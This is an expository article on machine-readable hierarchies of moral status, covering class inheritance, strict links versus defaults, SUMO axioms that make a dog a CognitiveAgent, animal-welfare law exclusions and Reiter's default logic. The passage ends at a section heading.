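# Exceptions, defaults and conflicting inheritance in machine-readable hierarchies of moral status

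## What is a moral status ontology, and how does a class pass on protection?

A moral status ontology is a formal description of kinds of beings from which a computer program can infer which beings have protection, and what kind. In philosophy, ontology is the study of what exists, but in computer science an ontology is a description of classes, their members and their relations that is precise enough for a program to draw conclusions from it. Biologists maintain large ontologies of genes, and hospitals maintain them for diseases. There have been few attempts to build one for moral status, but researchers in artificial intelligence have studied the main logical difficulty since the 1970s, which is what a program should conclude about a member of a class that doesn't fit the rule for that class.

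### Classes, members and inheritance

A class is a kind, such as *rat* or *mammal*, and its members are the individuals of that kind. A laboratory rat named Pip is a member of *rat*, and *rat* is a subclass of *mammal* because every rat is a mammal. A program uses these links for inheritance, which means applying a statement about a class to its subclasses and their members.

The idea of inheritance goes back to Aristotle, who defined each category by the wider kind it belongs to and the feature that sets it apart. *Building, Sharing, and Merging Ontologies* describes inheritance as combining all those features along the path above a category. A living thing is an animate material substance, and a human is a rational, sensitive, animate, material substance. The entry for *human* only needs to add "rational", since the other features are inherited.

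Modern systems work in much the same way. *ApplE*, an ontology of applied ethics (Aijaz, Mutharaju and Kumar, 2025), makes bioethics a subclass of applied ethics, and applied ethics a subclass of ethics. It also lists narrative ethics as a member of bioethics. A program can then infer that narrative ethics is a member of ethics, even though nobody entered that fact.

A class can pass on a protection in the same way it passes on a descriptive feature. A laboratory that keeps ten thousand mammals might want its software to flag any procedure that would be cruel to one of them. If it attaches the rule to the class *mammal*, one statement covers all ten thousand and every animal born later, provided that somebody classifies it correctly. If it kept a list of named animals instead, someone would have to add every newborn, and any animal left off by mistake would go unprotected. With the class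 rule, the software can also show why an animal is protected (Pip is a rat, rats are mammals, mammals have this protection), and a change in policy means editing one line. The drawback is that a mistake about a broad class affects everything below it.

### Moral status, patients and agents

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* gives the example of an animal whose suffering people have some reason to avoid for the animal's sake, regardless of the consequences for others.

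A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, and a moral agent is a being that can do wrong. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) quotes the philosopher Kenneth Himma's definition of a moral agent as one that chooses freely, deliberates about what it ought to do, and applies moral rules correctly in the standard cases. A baby can do none of this, but Pablo (2022) points out that moral agents should still care about its well-being, so it is a patient but not an agent. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that philosophers normally take all agents to be patients as well.

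"Can be wronged" fits some moral theories better than others. On a non-utilitarian view, ignoring the reasons that a being's status creates is wrong and also wrongs that being. A utilitarian needs only the weaker idea that the being's welfare is included in the sum that determines which action is best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that utilitarians could also talk of wronging, but don't need to. The difference matters little for designing a hierarchy, because both views require knowing which beings count.

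Moral status is different from protection, which here means any rule in a being's favour that a hierarchy attaches to a class. Such a rule may exist for somebody else's benefit. Kant held that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat other humans. His view gives animals protection but no moral status. So if a program outputs "protected" for Pip, we can conclude that somebody attached a rule to a class and that Pip falls under it, but not that Pip matters for her own sake.

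Philosophers don't agree on the classes either. Most people give cognitively unimpaired adults, infants and people with cognitive impairments the highest status, but there is no such consensus about fetuses, humans incapable of consciousness, or great apes. Some philosophers extend the question to trees, species and ecosystems. Anyone who writes a hierarchy has to take a position on some of these cases before running any inferences.

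### What people have built so far

*Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories* (Rautenbach and Keet, 2020) presents the General Ethical Theory model, or Genet, which contains the plainest machine-readable account of who counts morally. Genet is designed to let a machine switch between moral theories. A user picks a base theory, such as utilitarianism, and fills in the details to produce a short structured file. Rautenbach and Keet also converted the model to OWL, the web ontology language, so that standard reasoning programs could work with it.

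Each theory in Genet must include at least one of four kinds of moral patient: *human*, *otherAnimal*, *nature* and *otherSentient*. This minimum excludes moral nihilism, the view that no person or thing deserves moral consideration, which would allow the machine to do anything. Of the four theories that Rautenbach and Keet model, utilitarianism, egoism and Kantianism have only humans as patients. Christian divine command theory, on which right actions are those God wills, also covers animals and nature. Restricting utilitarianism to humans is odd, since Bentham counted animal suffering, but Rautenbach and Keet do mention related theories that cover more kinds of patient.

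A class gains protection through a theory's principles. Each principle names a type of action or consequence, marks it good or bad, and specifies whether it concerns the agent, the patients or both. Being listed as a patient may bring a class little protection. The egoist file lists humans as patients, but all its principles serve only the agent. The divine command file can protect too much, since it forbids killing patients and lists nature among them, which read literally forbids felling a tree. Rautenbach and Keet allow no exceptions to a principle because they worry that if lying becomes permissible to save a life, someone will ask for a further exception to prevent serious harm, then minor harm, until nothing remains of the rule.

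Genet's kinds are also flat, with nothing between *otherAnimal* and Pip, so a theory that includes animals treats a rat and an oyster alike. Rautenbach and Keet considered a finer division but left it for later because they did not find enough unambiguous material to build one.

The Formal Ethics Ontology instead aims to define duty-based ethics, virtue ethics and utilitarianism within SUMO, a large general-purpose ontology (zariuq, 2022, *Formalization of Ethical Theory*). The worked example is an organ transplant involving two hospital patients, one dying and one healthy. Under the duty-based rule, the surgery goes ahead if there is informed consent. The virtue rule requires consent and a practically wise surgeon, and the utilitarian rule requires that utility be greater after the surgery than before. The project, later renamed the Formal Ethics Seed Ontology, also contains sketches of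 a prohibition on killing and of the Golden Rule. Its introductory documents concentrate on how each school judges a choice. They do not list the kinds of beings that are protected, and the transplant case hardly raises the question because everyone involved can be treated as an adult human.

The Universal Moral Grammar ontology is based on Marc Hauser's psychological hypothesis that humans have an innate moral faculty, comparable to the innate grammar that Noam Chomsky proposed for language. *A Universal Moral Grammar (UMG) Ontology* (DeBellis, 2018) describes an OWL model with more than 40 scenarios from the research literature and rules for several moral systems. DeBellis's slides define a moral agent as an agent that places value on events and states. They also define moral events and moral states, but no class for the being acted upon.

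DeBellis's utilitarian rule picks the option with the higher mean well-being. In one example, a policy of maximising wealth gives 95% of people a well-being of −1 and 5% a well-being of 100, for a mean of 4.05. A policy of minimising inequality gives everyone 4, so the rule picks maximising wealth by a margin of 0.05. Adding another group of beings to the average, such as the animals that the policy affects, could reverse such a narrow result, but the rule takes as given which beings to include.

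ApplE divides agents into active agents, who act, and passive agents, who receive the effects of an action. *Passive agent* looks closer to what a moral status ontology needs, but it does not mean the same as *moral patient*. ApplE's examples of agents include companies and governments as well as persons and animals. A decision can affect a company, but few philosophers would conclude that the company therefore matters for its own sake.

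None of this counts against the three projects that set out to model moral decisions, since a rough idea of who is affected may be enough for them. But it means a graded hierarchy of protected classes has to come from somewhere else, and the law is a good place to look.

### The rat example

Five statements make up a small hierarchy, the rat example:

1. Research-bred rats are rats.
2. Rats are mammals.
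3. Mammals are normally inspected.
4. Mammals are normally protected from cruelty.
5. Research-bred rats are not inspected.

The fifth statement is the US Animal Welfare Act's definition of "animal", as given in govinfo's *Title 7—Agriculture*, which the Government Publishing Office certified in August 2025. The definition names dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters and rabbits, and adds other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture determines are being used for research, for exhibition or as pets. It excludes birds, rats of the genus *Rattus* and mice of the genus *Mus* when they are "bred for use in research". Congress added that exclusion in 2002. In the same law it linked the definition to inspection by asking for a report on what would follow from covering these animals, including how much extra money the inspection service would need for the additional facilities.

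The example simplifies the law in several ways. Inspectors visit facilities, not individual mammals. The Act does not begin from the class *mammal*, and its exclusion covers rats bred for research but not wild-caught rats in the same laboratory. The Act also removes research-bred rats from the legal class *animal*, and so from every rule in the Act that depends on that class, whereas statement 5 exempts them only from inspections.

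Statement 4 has no source in the Act. It is a stipulation that gives the hierarchy a second protection, which the rule about inspection should not affect. The desired result is that Pip, a research-bred rat, goes without inspection but keeps her protection from cruelty.

Statements 1 and 2 are strict links, which hold for every member of a class without exception. Every rat, for example, is a mammal. Statements 3 and 4 are defaults, marked by the word "normally". A default holds for the members of a class unless something defeats it. Statement 5 is strict as it stands, because the exclusion in the Act does not include the word "normally". It can be weakened to a default, "research-bred rats are normally not inspected", which allows for a laboratory that invites the inspectors in.

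The two kinds of statement behave differently when new information arrives. A logic is monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001), slightly adapted, where $\Sigma$ is a set of premises and $\varphi$ a conclusion:

$$\text{if } \Sigma \vdash \varphi, \text{ then } \Sigma \cup \Sigma' \vdash \varphi$$

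$\varphi$ still follows, whatever extra premises $\Sigma'$ contains. Ordinary deductive logic has this property, which suits strict links but not defaults. If Pip is a rat, then she is a mammal, and no later information will change that. But a program told only that Pip is a rat should conclude that she is inspected. It should withdraw that conclusion once it is told that she was bred for research, just as people stop supposing that the bird Tweety flies when they hear that she is a penguin.

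### Four kinds of hard case

Pip is an exception, a clear member of a class who lacks a property that its members normally have. Nobody doubts that she is a mammal, and the default about mammals is still a good one. *Know your exceptions* (Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz, 2024) distinguishes exceptions from counter-examples and errors, which are easily mistaken for them. A counter-example shows that the general statement is false, while an error is a fault in the individual's record. With an exception, both the statement and the record are correct. If the hierarchy had claimed that all mammals without exception are inspected, Pip would be a counter-example and someone would have to rewrite the claim. If a typist had ticked the wrong box, someone would have to correct Pip's file. Because she is an exception, the default and her file both stay as they are, and the reasoning has to accommodate both.

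A conflict arises when two classes of one being support opposite conclusions about it. For example, the Act names rabbits among the animals it covers but excludes farm animals intended for food. If a program encodes these provisions as two defaults, "rabbits are normally inspected" and "food animals are normally not inspected", a rabbit on a meat farm falls under both. Neither class contains the other, since many rabbits are pets and most food animals are not rabbits. A lawyer can argue from the wording and order of the clauses, but a program with only the two defaults has neither. The same conflict appears in the logicians' stock example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker (so normally a pacifist) and a Republican (so normally not).

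A borderline entity is harder to place in the hierarchy because it is indeterminate whether it belongs to the class. Suppose a hierarchy protects *sentient beings*, and consider a human fetus at a stage when the capacity to feel is only gradually emerging. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the properties philosophers most often cite as the basis of moral status, including sentience, come in degrees. A theory therefore has to justify both its choice of property and how much of that property is enough. Better brain scans would not settle the matter if the word "sentient" has no sharp boundary, which is why Sacco and colleagues treat vagueness as a matter of meaning.

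Ignorance can produce a case that looks much the same. Suppose a rat is loose in a laboratory corridor, with no tag and no record. The boundary between rats bred for research and other rats is clear enough, but nobody knows which side this rat falls on. The missing record would settle the question. Someone designing a hierarchy should want the program to request more information about the rat, but not to wait for information about the fetus that may not exist.

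The unknown feature may also be one that moral status itself depends on, as with an AI system whose consciousness is uncertain. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) proposes that obligations towards such a system should change in kind as the evidence passes certain thresholds, and that between thresholds, uncertainty should affect how much weight its welfare receives. Such a protection depends on how much people know about a being as well as on what the being is, but a link from one class to another records only what the being is.

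## What goes wrong when every class link is strict?

The simplest way to build a hierarchy of moral status is to make every link strict, as the standard version of OWL does. This lets a program combine links in any order, and no later fact will overturn its conclusions. The computer scientist Ronald Brachman argued in the 1980s that a hierarchy that permits exceptions to everything no longer defines its classes.

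Many useful statements about kinds are true of most members and false of a few. If someone writes such a statement as a strict link, the program applies it to the exceptions too. This produces a contradiction if the ontology also contains a denial for those exceptions. Otherwise, the program includes beings that it shouldn't, without warning.

### How a dog becomes a person in SUMO

SUMO, the general ontology that the Formal Ethics Ontology extends, has about 25,000 terms and 80,000 axioms (formal statements that a program takes as true), including its specialised extensions. Its SentientAgent class is close to the idea of a moral patient, and its CognitiveAgent class is close to that of a moral agent. In the *SentientAgent* entry, from November 2001, a SentientAgent is an agent that has rights, whether or not it has responsibilities and can reason. A CognitiveAgent is a SentientAgent that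 does have responsibilities and can reason, deliberate and make plans. The *CognitiveAgent* entry describes this as "essentially the legal/ethical notion of a person". Humans are CognitiveAgents, and the entry lists chimpanzees, gorillas, dolphins and whales as possible ones. The developers give domesticated animals as an example of SentientAgents that are not CognitiveAgents.

One axiom in the same version undoes that example. In logical notation, where $e$ is an event and $x$ is whoever carries it out:

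$$\text{Learning}(e) \wedge \text{agent}(e, x) \rightarrow \text{CognitiveAgent}(x)$$

Under one SUMO axiom, whatever learns is a CognitiveAgent, and SUMO's *Learning* entry covers any process that relates to acquiring information. If a dog named Rex learns to sit, the axiom makes him a CognitiveAgent. By the developers' description, he is then a person with responsibilities. He also qualifies for relations that SUMO reserves for CognitiveAgents, such as having an employer or occupying a position.

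Deleting the axiom would not help. The 2001 version classifies learning as an intentional process, and another axiom makes anyone who carries out an intentional process a CognitiveAgent, so learning would still make Rex a CognitiveAgent.

Organizations qualify as cognitive agents more directly. SUMO's *CognitiveAgent comparison table* lists OrganizationUnit as a kind of CognitiveAgent and gives the Shell Corporation as an instance, so Shell inherits rights and the ability to reason. The rights may be acceptable to a lawyer, because companies do have legal rights. But the same class also includes Shell's accounting department and the position of mail room supervisor. A unit can belong to the class without having any members, so, read literally, the hierarchy implies that a vacant supervisor position can deliberate and make plans.

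A newborn baby is a more awkward case because the link looks natural. SUMO's *Human comparison table* places Human under both CognitiveAgent and Primate. Every human is a primate, but the link to CognitiveAgent is true of most humans past early childhood. If that link is strict, a newborn also inherits responsibilities and the ability to reason. Some philosophers would accept that a newborn has the full status of a person because of the kind it belongs to, but having that status does not mean it can reason.

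A program can prove from this that Rex is a CognitiveAgent, but not that Rex is a person or has rights. A human reader has to infer that from the English descriptions, the only place the words "rights" and "person" appear. No axiom gives rights to SentientAgents, and the relation *holdsRight* accepts any agent, which in SUMO means anything that plays an active part in some process.

I don't think this makes the error harmless, since people choose classes by reading the descriptions.

 

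Including too many beings in a protected class can hurt the beings in it. Suppose a hospital's developer reads that a CognitiveAgent is a person and adds a rule that nobody may operate on one without its consent. Rex cannot consent, so the rule blocks the operation that would save his leg. It blocks a newborn's heart surgery for the same reason.

A consistency check does not flag the result, because no axiom conflicts with it. The remark that domesticated animals are not CognitiveAgents is only a comment, which the check ignores. Testing the ontology on questions with known answers can reveal errors of this kind. *Adimen-SUMO*, a translation of SUMO into first-order logic, has been tested this way, and *Black-box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies Using WordNet* (2017) reports corrections to more than 100 defective axioms.

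### What has changed since 2001

SUMO's main file, Merge.kif, contains both SUMO's basic classes and the machinery for writing axioms (Allen 2020, *Semantic Modeling with SUMO*). The file is still in use. SUMO's *Manifest* lists it as part of an installation running software from July 2026, and SUMO's *What's New* records a theorem prover built specially for SUMO in the same month.

Some of the relevant axioms have changed. In 2001 any agent could fill the first slot of the relation *knows*. In the version of Merge.kif displayed in 2025, only a CognitiveAgent can, according to the *knows* entry in Sigma KEE, the software that SUMO's developers use for browsing and reasoning. Under another axiom in the file, a learner knows what it has learned once the learning is over. So if Rex learns that his bowl is in the kitchen, he knows it, and if he knows it, he is a CognitiveAgent. This derivation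 takes one more step than it did in 2001 but reaches the same conclusion.

The change also makes anything that sees an object a CognitiveAgent, because under the axiom about seeing, whoever sees an object knows some fact about its colour. Pip, the research-bred rat, therefore becomes a CognitiveAgent the first time she looks at a food pellet.

These derivations use the restriction on *knows* to infer that whoever knows something is a person. A programmer could instead use it to reject any entry in which a non-person knows something. The software would then not class Rex and Pip as persons, but the ontology could not record that a dog knows where its bowl is.

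Organizations have moved too. In Sigma KEE's *Group* entry, Organization is a kind of Group, and Group is a kind of AutonomousAgent, the current name for the old class of agents. A flock of sheep is also a Group. But under an axiom about counting, whoever counts things knows how many there are, so a company that counts its stock is still a CognitiveAgent.

A better approach, used elsewhere in the file, is to tie legal standing to a capacity that the individual has at the time. Sigma KEE's *agent* entry includes an axiom that gives something the attribute LegalAgent during a period if and only if it can take legal action, or have legal action taken against it, during that period. A puppy or a company gets the attribute only if it meets this test, whatever its class.

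### An empty class

If SUMO's developers had turned their comment into an axiom, and stated strictly that domesticated animals are not CognitiveAgents, Rex would have caused a contradiction instead of a quiet mistake. The rat example shows how this happens. Here are its five statements with every "normally" removed, in the notation of description logic, where $\sqsubseteq$ means "is a subclass of" and $\neg$ means "not":

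1. $\text{ResearchRat} \sqsubseteq \text{Rat}$
2. $\text{Rat} \sqsubseteq \text{Mammal}$
3. $\text{Mammal} \sqsubseteq \text{Inspected}$
4. $\text{Mammal} \sqsubseteq \text{ProtectedFromCruelty}$
5. $\text{ResearchRat} \sqsubseteq \neg\text{Inspected}$

The first three statements together give $\text{ResearchRat} \sqsubseteq \text{Inspected}$. Statement 5 puts the same class outside *Inspected*. Any research-bred rat would have to be both inside and outside, which is impossible, so there cannot be any:

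$$\text{ResearchRat} \sqsubseteq \text{Inspected} \sqcap \neg\text{Inspected} \sqsubseteq \bot$$

The symbol $\sqcap$ means "and", and $\bot$ stands for the class with no members. Logicians call a class like this unsatisfiable, meaning that it has no members in any situation where all the statements are true.

The ontology is still consistent, because all five statements are true of a world with plenty of mammals and no research-bred rats. A reasoning program will still give sensible answers about monkeys and rabbits, but its answers about research-bred rats will be useless. It will confirm both that all of them have protection from cruelty and that none of them do, since any statement about every member of an empty class is trivially true. Someone who asks only whether all research-bred rats are protected will be reassured for no good reason.

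*A Polynomial Time Subsumption Algorithm for Nominal Safe $\mathcal{ELO}_{\perp}$ under Rational Closure* (Casini, Straccia and Meyer, 2018) uses a close parallel from biology as its opening example. The red blood cells of vertebrates normally have a nucleus, but those of mammals normally don't. If these links are strict, it follows that mammalian red blood cells do not exist. Bovine red blood cells do not exist either, because a subclass of an empty class is also empty. Congress could have defined "animal" differently, but the exception for mammalian red blood cells is a fact of biology, and careful wording cannot keep such exceptions out of an ontology of living things.

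### From one rat to every statement

Now the laboratory enters Pip into the system as a research-bred rat. Statements 1 to 3 imply that she is inspected, and statement 5 implies that she is not. The class might have been empty before, but the contradiction now applies to a member of it.

From here a program can prove anything. Let $Q$ be any statement at all, such as "Rex is a decapod".

1. Pip is inspected.
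2. So either Pip is inspected or $Q$ is true. (An "or" statement is true if one side is.)
3. Pip is not inspected.
4. So $Q$ is true, because the other side of step 2 has been ruled out.

The argument works for any $Q$, including "monkeys have no protection from cruelty" and its opposite, so one correct record about one rat has made the software useless for all ten thousand mammals in the building.

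OWL reasoners usually report that the ontology is inconsistent and stop answering questions, which is inconvenient but safe. A general theorem prover asked to prove $Q$, however, may return a proof, and a user who doesn't read it won't notice that a statement about monkeys rests on a rat's inspection record. The danger grows with the size of the ontology, because the two conflicting axioms may be in files that different people wrote years apart.

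### Writing the exception into the rule

The obvious repair is to make statement 3 true by naming the exception in it:

$$\text{Mammal} \sqcap \neg\text{ResearchRat} \sqsubseteq \text{Inspected}$$

The revised rule is that mammals other than research-bred rats are inspected. It no longer applies to Pip, so the contradiction goes away, and she is still protected from cruelty because statement 4 hasn't changed. This solution works well for a hierarchy with one exception.

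It scales badly. The US Animal Welfare Act also excludes mice bred for research and farm animals intended for food, so the rule needs two more conditions:

$$\text{Mammal} \sqcap \neg\text{ResearchRat} \sqcap \neg\text{ResearchMouse} \sqcap \neg\text{FoodAnimal} \sqsubseteq \text{Inspected}$$

Under the original rule, the program needed only the fact that rabbits are mammals to conclude that a rabbit named Clover is inspected. It now has to prove that she is not a rat, not a mouse and not raised for food. The first two follow if somebody has entered the fact that no rabbit is a rat or a mouse. The third does not follow from any fact about rabbits in general, because farms raise some of them for food, so a person has to record it for Clover individually. If that person forgets, the program cannot conclude that Clover is inspected, even though no exception applies to her.

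The rat loose in the corridor has the same problem. A program with the default "mammals are normally inspected" would treat her as covered unless its data showed otherwise. With the rewritten rule, it treats her as covered only if its data shows that she wasn't bred for research. Each exception adds to what an animal's record must contain before the animal gets any protection.

Exceptions can also have exceptions. Suppose a laboratory invites the inspectors in, so its research-bred rats are inspected. Someone then has to amend statement 5, which excludes every research-bred rat from inspection, and add a rule requiring inspection for these rats. This loses the attraction of a hierarchy, which was that a change in policy meant editing one line.

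### Moving the class

Another repair keeps the rule but moves research-bred rats out from under *Mammal*, so that they don't inherit inspection. This requires deleting statement 1 or statement 2, both of which are true. Pip also loses her protection from cruelty, which she inherited through *Mammal*. The US Act's exclusion of these rats from the legal class *animal* has the same kind of drawback.

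A less drastic version keeps Pip among the mammals and attaches the inspection rule to a new class, *InspectedMammal*. Monkeys, guinea pigs and wild-caught laboratory rats go into it, and research-bred rats stay outside. This gives the right answer on both protections. But if each kind can have only one parent, a designer may need a separate parent class for every combination of protections. Two protections can combine in four ways (both, neither, or either one alone), and $k$ independent protections can combine in $2^k$ ways, which is 1,024 for ten protections.

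Letting a class have several parents solves that problem, and most ontologies allow it. SUMO, for example, places humans under both Primate and CognitiveAgent. Ten protections then need only ten classes, and each kind links to the ones that apply. But the designer is now mostly listing which kinds get which protections, instead of having a rat inherit its protections from being a mammal.

### Listing only who is protected

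That list may be the best a strict hierarchy can do. Suppose that every rule states a sufficient condition for protection and that no rule ever denies it. Each rule has this form:

$$A_1(x) \wedge \dots \wedge A_n(x) \rightarrow B(x)$$

Each rule has the form "if $x$ belongs to all the classes $A_1$ to $A_n$, it also belongs to $B$". The records also only assert membership, as in "Pip is a rat". A short proof shows that no set of such rules and records, however large, can contradict itself.

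If every individual belonged to every class, every record would be true, because a record only places an individual in a class. Every rule would be true too, because its conclusion would always hold. All the statements can therefore be true together, so they don't contradict one another. This situation is absurd, since Pip would be a rat, a lobster and the Shell Corporation all at once, but the proof only needs it to be logically possible.

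Casini and colleagues rely on the same fact about $\mathcal{EL}$, a simple description logic that cannot express a clash. Every class in an $\mathcal{EL}$ ontology can have members, so they have to add the empty class $\bot$ to the language before they can study exceptions in it. Hackage's *SUMO transitive relation cache* describes a practical example, a file of 7,570 facts from SUMO that does not contain a single "not". The file is listed as "satisfiable", which follows almost automatically from the argument above.

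Positive rules and records are always consistent because they are all true in the imagined situation where everyone belongs to every class. The same situation prevents them from excluding anyone. A conclusion follows from premises only if it is true in every situation where they are true, and "Pip is not inspected" is false in this one. It therefore never follows from positive rules and records, however many there are. Omitting Pip from a positive list does not state that she is excluded.

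### The list in UK law

The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, which set up a committee to examine how government policy affects animals, takes this approach. It defines an animal as any vertebrate other than *Homo sapiens*, any cephalopod mollusc (such as an octopus or squid) and any decapod crustacean (such as a crab or lobster). An octopus qualifies as a cephalopod, even though most molluscs don't qualify. A rule that invertebrates are not protected would have needed exceptions for octopuses and crabs. The Act also lets ministers add other invertebrates to the definition, and these additions cannot conflict with anything already on the list.

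The phrase "other than *Homo sapiens*" looks like an exclusion, but as a rule it is harmless:

$$\text{Vertebrate}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Human}(x) \rightarrow \text{Animal}(x)$$

The "not" is in the rule's condition, and the conclusion is still positive, so the rule remains true if everyone belongs to every class. But the rule does require proof that a given vertebrate isn't human. A designer can provide this with one general statement that no rat is a human, and similar statements for other species. Because these statements are denials, adding them removes the guarantee of consistency, and entering Pip as both a rat and a human would again produce a contradiction.

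The UK's older law on animal research, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, has grown by addition, as a positive list can. It first covered living vertebrates other than humans. An order in 1993 added the common octopus, and amendments in 2012 extended this to all living cephalopods. The Act makes no exception for rats bred for research, so a laboratory in Britain would have to treat Pip as a protected animal. The 2012 version does not mention decapods, so a crab can be an animal under the 2022 Act without being protected under the 1986 Act. A program can hold both facts if its designer gives the two legal classes different names.

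Under one provision of the 1986 Act that does not fit the pattern, a mammal fetus is protected only once two thirds of the gestation period has passed. The rule "mammal fetuses in the last third of gestation are protected" is true but does not encode this limit, because a younger fetus is still a living vertebrate and the general rule protects it. Adding a narrower rule to a list of protections never removes anyone from it. The designer has to narrow the general rule itself, which is the repair that worked poorly for Clover.

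### When the program finds no answer

Suppose somebody asks a program with the 2022 list whether a honeybee is an animal under the Act. The program cannot prove that it is, but in OWL this doesn't prove that it isn't. OWL makes the open-world assumption, under which a statement that can't be proved from the ontology may still be true. Most databases instead make the closed-world assumption and treat whatever is missing as false, just as passengers conclude that there is no 3:15 train if the timetable doesn't show one.

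Under the open-world assumption, the answer to a question about protection can be provably yes, provably no, or neither. The answer is "neither" for the honeybee, and also for the rat in the corridor under the rewritten inspection rule. SUMO's translations have the same feature. *Applying the Closed World Assumption to SUMO-based FOL Ontologies* (2018) points out that Adimen-SUMO sometimes offers no way to infer negative facts because it makes the open-world assumption.

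An interface can easily hide this distinction. If it shows a green tick for "protected" and a blank for everything else, staff will read the blank as "unprotected", although the program has not proved that. This mistake is dangerous in a moral status ontology because the beings nobody has classified yet are likely to be the unfamiliar ones. A safer interface would display "no" only when the program has a proof of it, and would send undecided cases to a person.

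For the legal question, however, "neither" is the wrong answer. The 2022 Act states what "animal" *means*, so a being that satisfies no line of the definition is not an animal for the Act's purposes. A designer can capture this by making the list a complete definition, where $\equiv$ means "has exactly the same members as" and $\sqcup$ means "or":

$$\text{Animal} \equiv (\text{Vertebrate} \sqcap \neg\text{Human}) \sqcup \text{Cephalopod} \sqcup \text{Decapod}$$

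If the ontology also states that bees are not vertebrates, cephalopods or decapods, the program can prove that a honeybee is not an animal under the Act. But this exclusion makes contradictions possible again. If ministers extend the Act to bees and someone adds "bees are animals" without rewriting the definition, the class of bees becomes empty, as the class of research-bred rats did.

The closed-world assumption makes the same change easier. The program treats bees as outside the Act because nothing on the list covers them. Once someone adds bees to the list, the program no longer draws that conclusion, and nobody has to rewrite the other lines. But a program that treats a gap in the list as a "no" is already using a default, and here a new premise has removed an old conclusion, which cannot happen in a monotonic logic.

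## How do defaults let a subclass differ from its parent?

With defaults, the rule about inspecting mammals can stay as it is, and a rule about research-bred rats overrides it for Pip.

### Tweety and the default rule

In the standard example, birds fly, penguins are birds, and penguins do not fly. Reiter (1978), in *On Reasoning by Default*, showed that strict rules fail here as they did for Pip and Clover. The rule "birds fly" contradicts the facts about penguins unless it lists its exceptions, but then a program that knows only that Tweety is a bird cannot conclude that she flies.

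Reiter's solution was a new kind of rule, which he developed into a full logic in *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979). A default in this logic has a premise, a consistency check and a conclusion. For birds, it looks like this:

$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : \text{Flies}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)}$$

The premise is to the left of the colon, the consistency check is to the right, and the conclusion is below the line. If the program can derive that $x$ is a bird, and cannot derive that $x$ doesn't fly, it concludes that $x$ flies, without needing proof that $x$ isn't a penguin.

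The consistency check creates a circle, because what the program can derive now depends on what it cannot derive. Reiter dealt with this by defining acceptable sets of conclusions, called extensions, through a guess and a test. In the notation of Etherington (1983), in *Formalizing Non-Monotonic Reasoning Systems*, $W$ is the set of facts and strict links, and $D$ is the set of defaults. Let $E$ be a guess at the complete set of conclusions. Then $\Gamma(E)$ is the smallest set that contains:

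- everything in $W$;
- everything that follows from its own members by ordinary logic;
- the conclusion of every default in $D$ whose premise is in $\Gamma(E)$ and whose consistency check does not contradict $E$.

The guess is an extension if $\Gamma(E) = E$, meaning that the test returns exactly the set it started from.

Suppose $W$ contains "Tweety is a bird", "penguins are birds" and the strict rule "penguins do not fly". The guess that Tweety flies passes, because nothing contradicts the default and applying it gives back the guess. A guess that leaves the question open fails, because the default adds "Tweety flies", which the guess lacks. The guess that she doesn't fly also fails, because it blocks the default and nothing in $W$ or $D$ supports it. So the only extension contains "Tweety flies". If someone then adds that she is a penguin, $W$ implies that she doesn't fly, so the default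 no longer applies and the only extension contains "Tweety does not fly".

The rat example works just as well if statement 5 stays strict. Pip is a research-bred rat, so she is not inspected, and that conclusion blocks the default about inspecting mammals. The default about cruelty still applies to her.

But a strict exception makes the program infer that the unidentified rat in the corridor was not bred for research. The program concludes by default that this rat is inspected, and statement 5 rules out inspection for every research-bred rat, so the inference follows by ordinary logic. In a research laboratory it is probably false, and the program's only evidence for it is a general rule about mammals. Weakening statement 5 to "research-bred rats are normally not inspected" prevents the inference, because Reiter's defaults run only from premise to conclusion.

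### Why plain defaults leave Tweety undecided

Weakening the exception causes a problem of its own. Suppose that "penguins do not fly" also becomes a default:

$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : \text{Flies}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)} \qquad \frac{\text{Penguin}(x) : \neg\text{Flies}(x)}{\neg\text{Flies}(x)}$$

If Tweety is a penguin, she satisfies the premises of both defaults. Applying either default blocks the other, so there are two extensions, one in which she flies and one in which she doesn't. Both pass the test, and Reiter's definition doesn't rank them. Pip's case likewise has one extension with inspections and one without.

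People who know about penguins avoid this hesitation by using specificity, the principle that information about a narrower class overrides information about a wider one. Plain defaults don't include this principle, so someone has to add it.

One way is to put the exception into the consistency check of the general rule:

$$\frac{\text{Bird}(x) : \text{Flies}(x) \wedge \neg\text{Penguin}(x)}{\text{Flies}(x)}$$

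The rule now applies only if it is consistent to suppose that $x$ flies and is not a penguin. This supposition is inconsistent for a known penguin, so Tweety does not fly in the only extension. This is better than writing exceptions into a strict rule, because Clover would get her inspection as long as the program had no evidence that she was raised for food. But someone still has to rewrite the general rule for each new exception.

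If every default has the same formula as its check and its conclusion, there is always at least one extension, but with extra conditions in the checks there may be none. Etherington gives three rules that amount to "$A$ unless $B$", "$B$ unless $C$" and "$C$ unless $A$". Applying any one of them leaves another that must also be applied, and applying any two undermines at least one of them. He could not find a natural situation with this pattern, and he proved that it cannot arise in a hierarchy without loops, so designers of moral status ontologies need not worry much about it.

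Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, left the general rules unchanged and compared the explanations for the two answers. His example is Edna, an emu. The first explanation, for her flying, uses the fact that she is a bird. The second, for her not flying, uses the fact that she is an emu. Poole tests whether each explanation would still work if the program had less information about her. Given only that Edna is a bird, the first would work but the second would not. No fact could make only the second work, because any fact that made her an emu would also make her a bird. The second explanation is therefore more specific, and Poole's method prefers it.

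The test works only if the program separates what is necessarily true in its subject area from what happens to be true of the case. It may suppose that Edna is not an emu, but not that emus are not birds. In the rat example, it may suppose that Pip is another kind of mammal, but it must keep "rats are mammals" fixed.

Defaults restore much of the appeal of a hierarchy because people can add rules without changing the old ones, or even knowing that a rule has exceptions. For example, someone can write the rule about mammals without having heard of research-bred rats.

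### Links, paths and overrides

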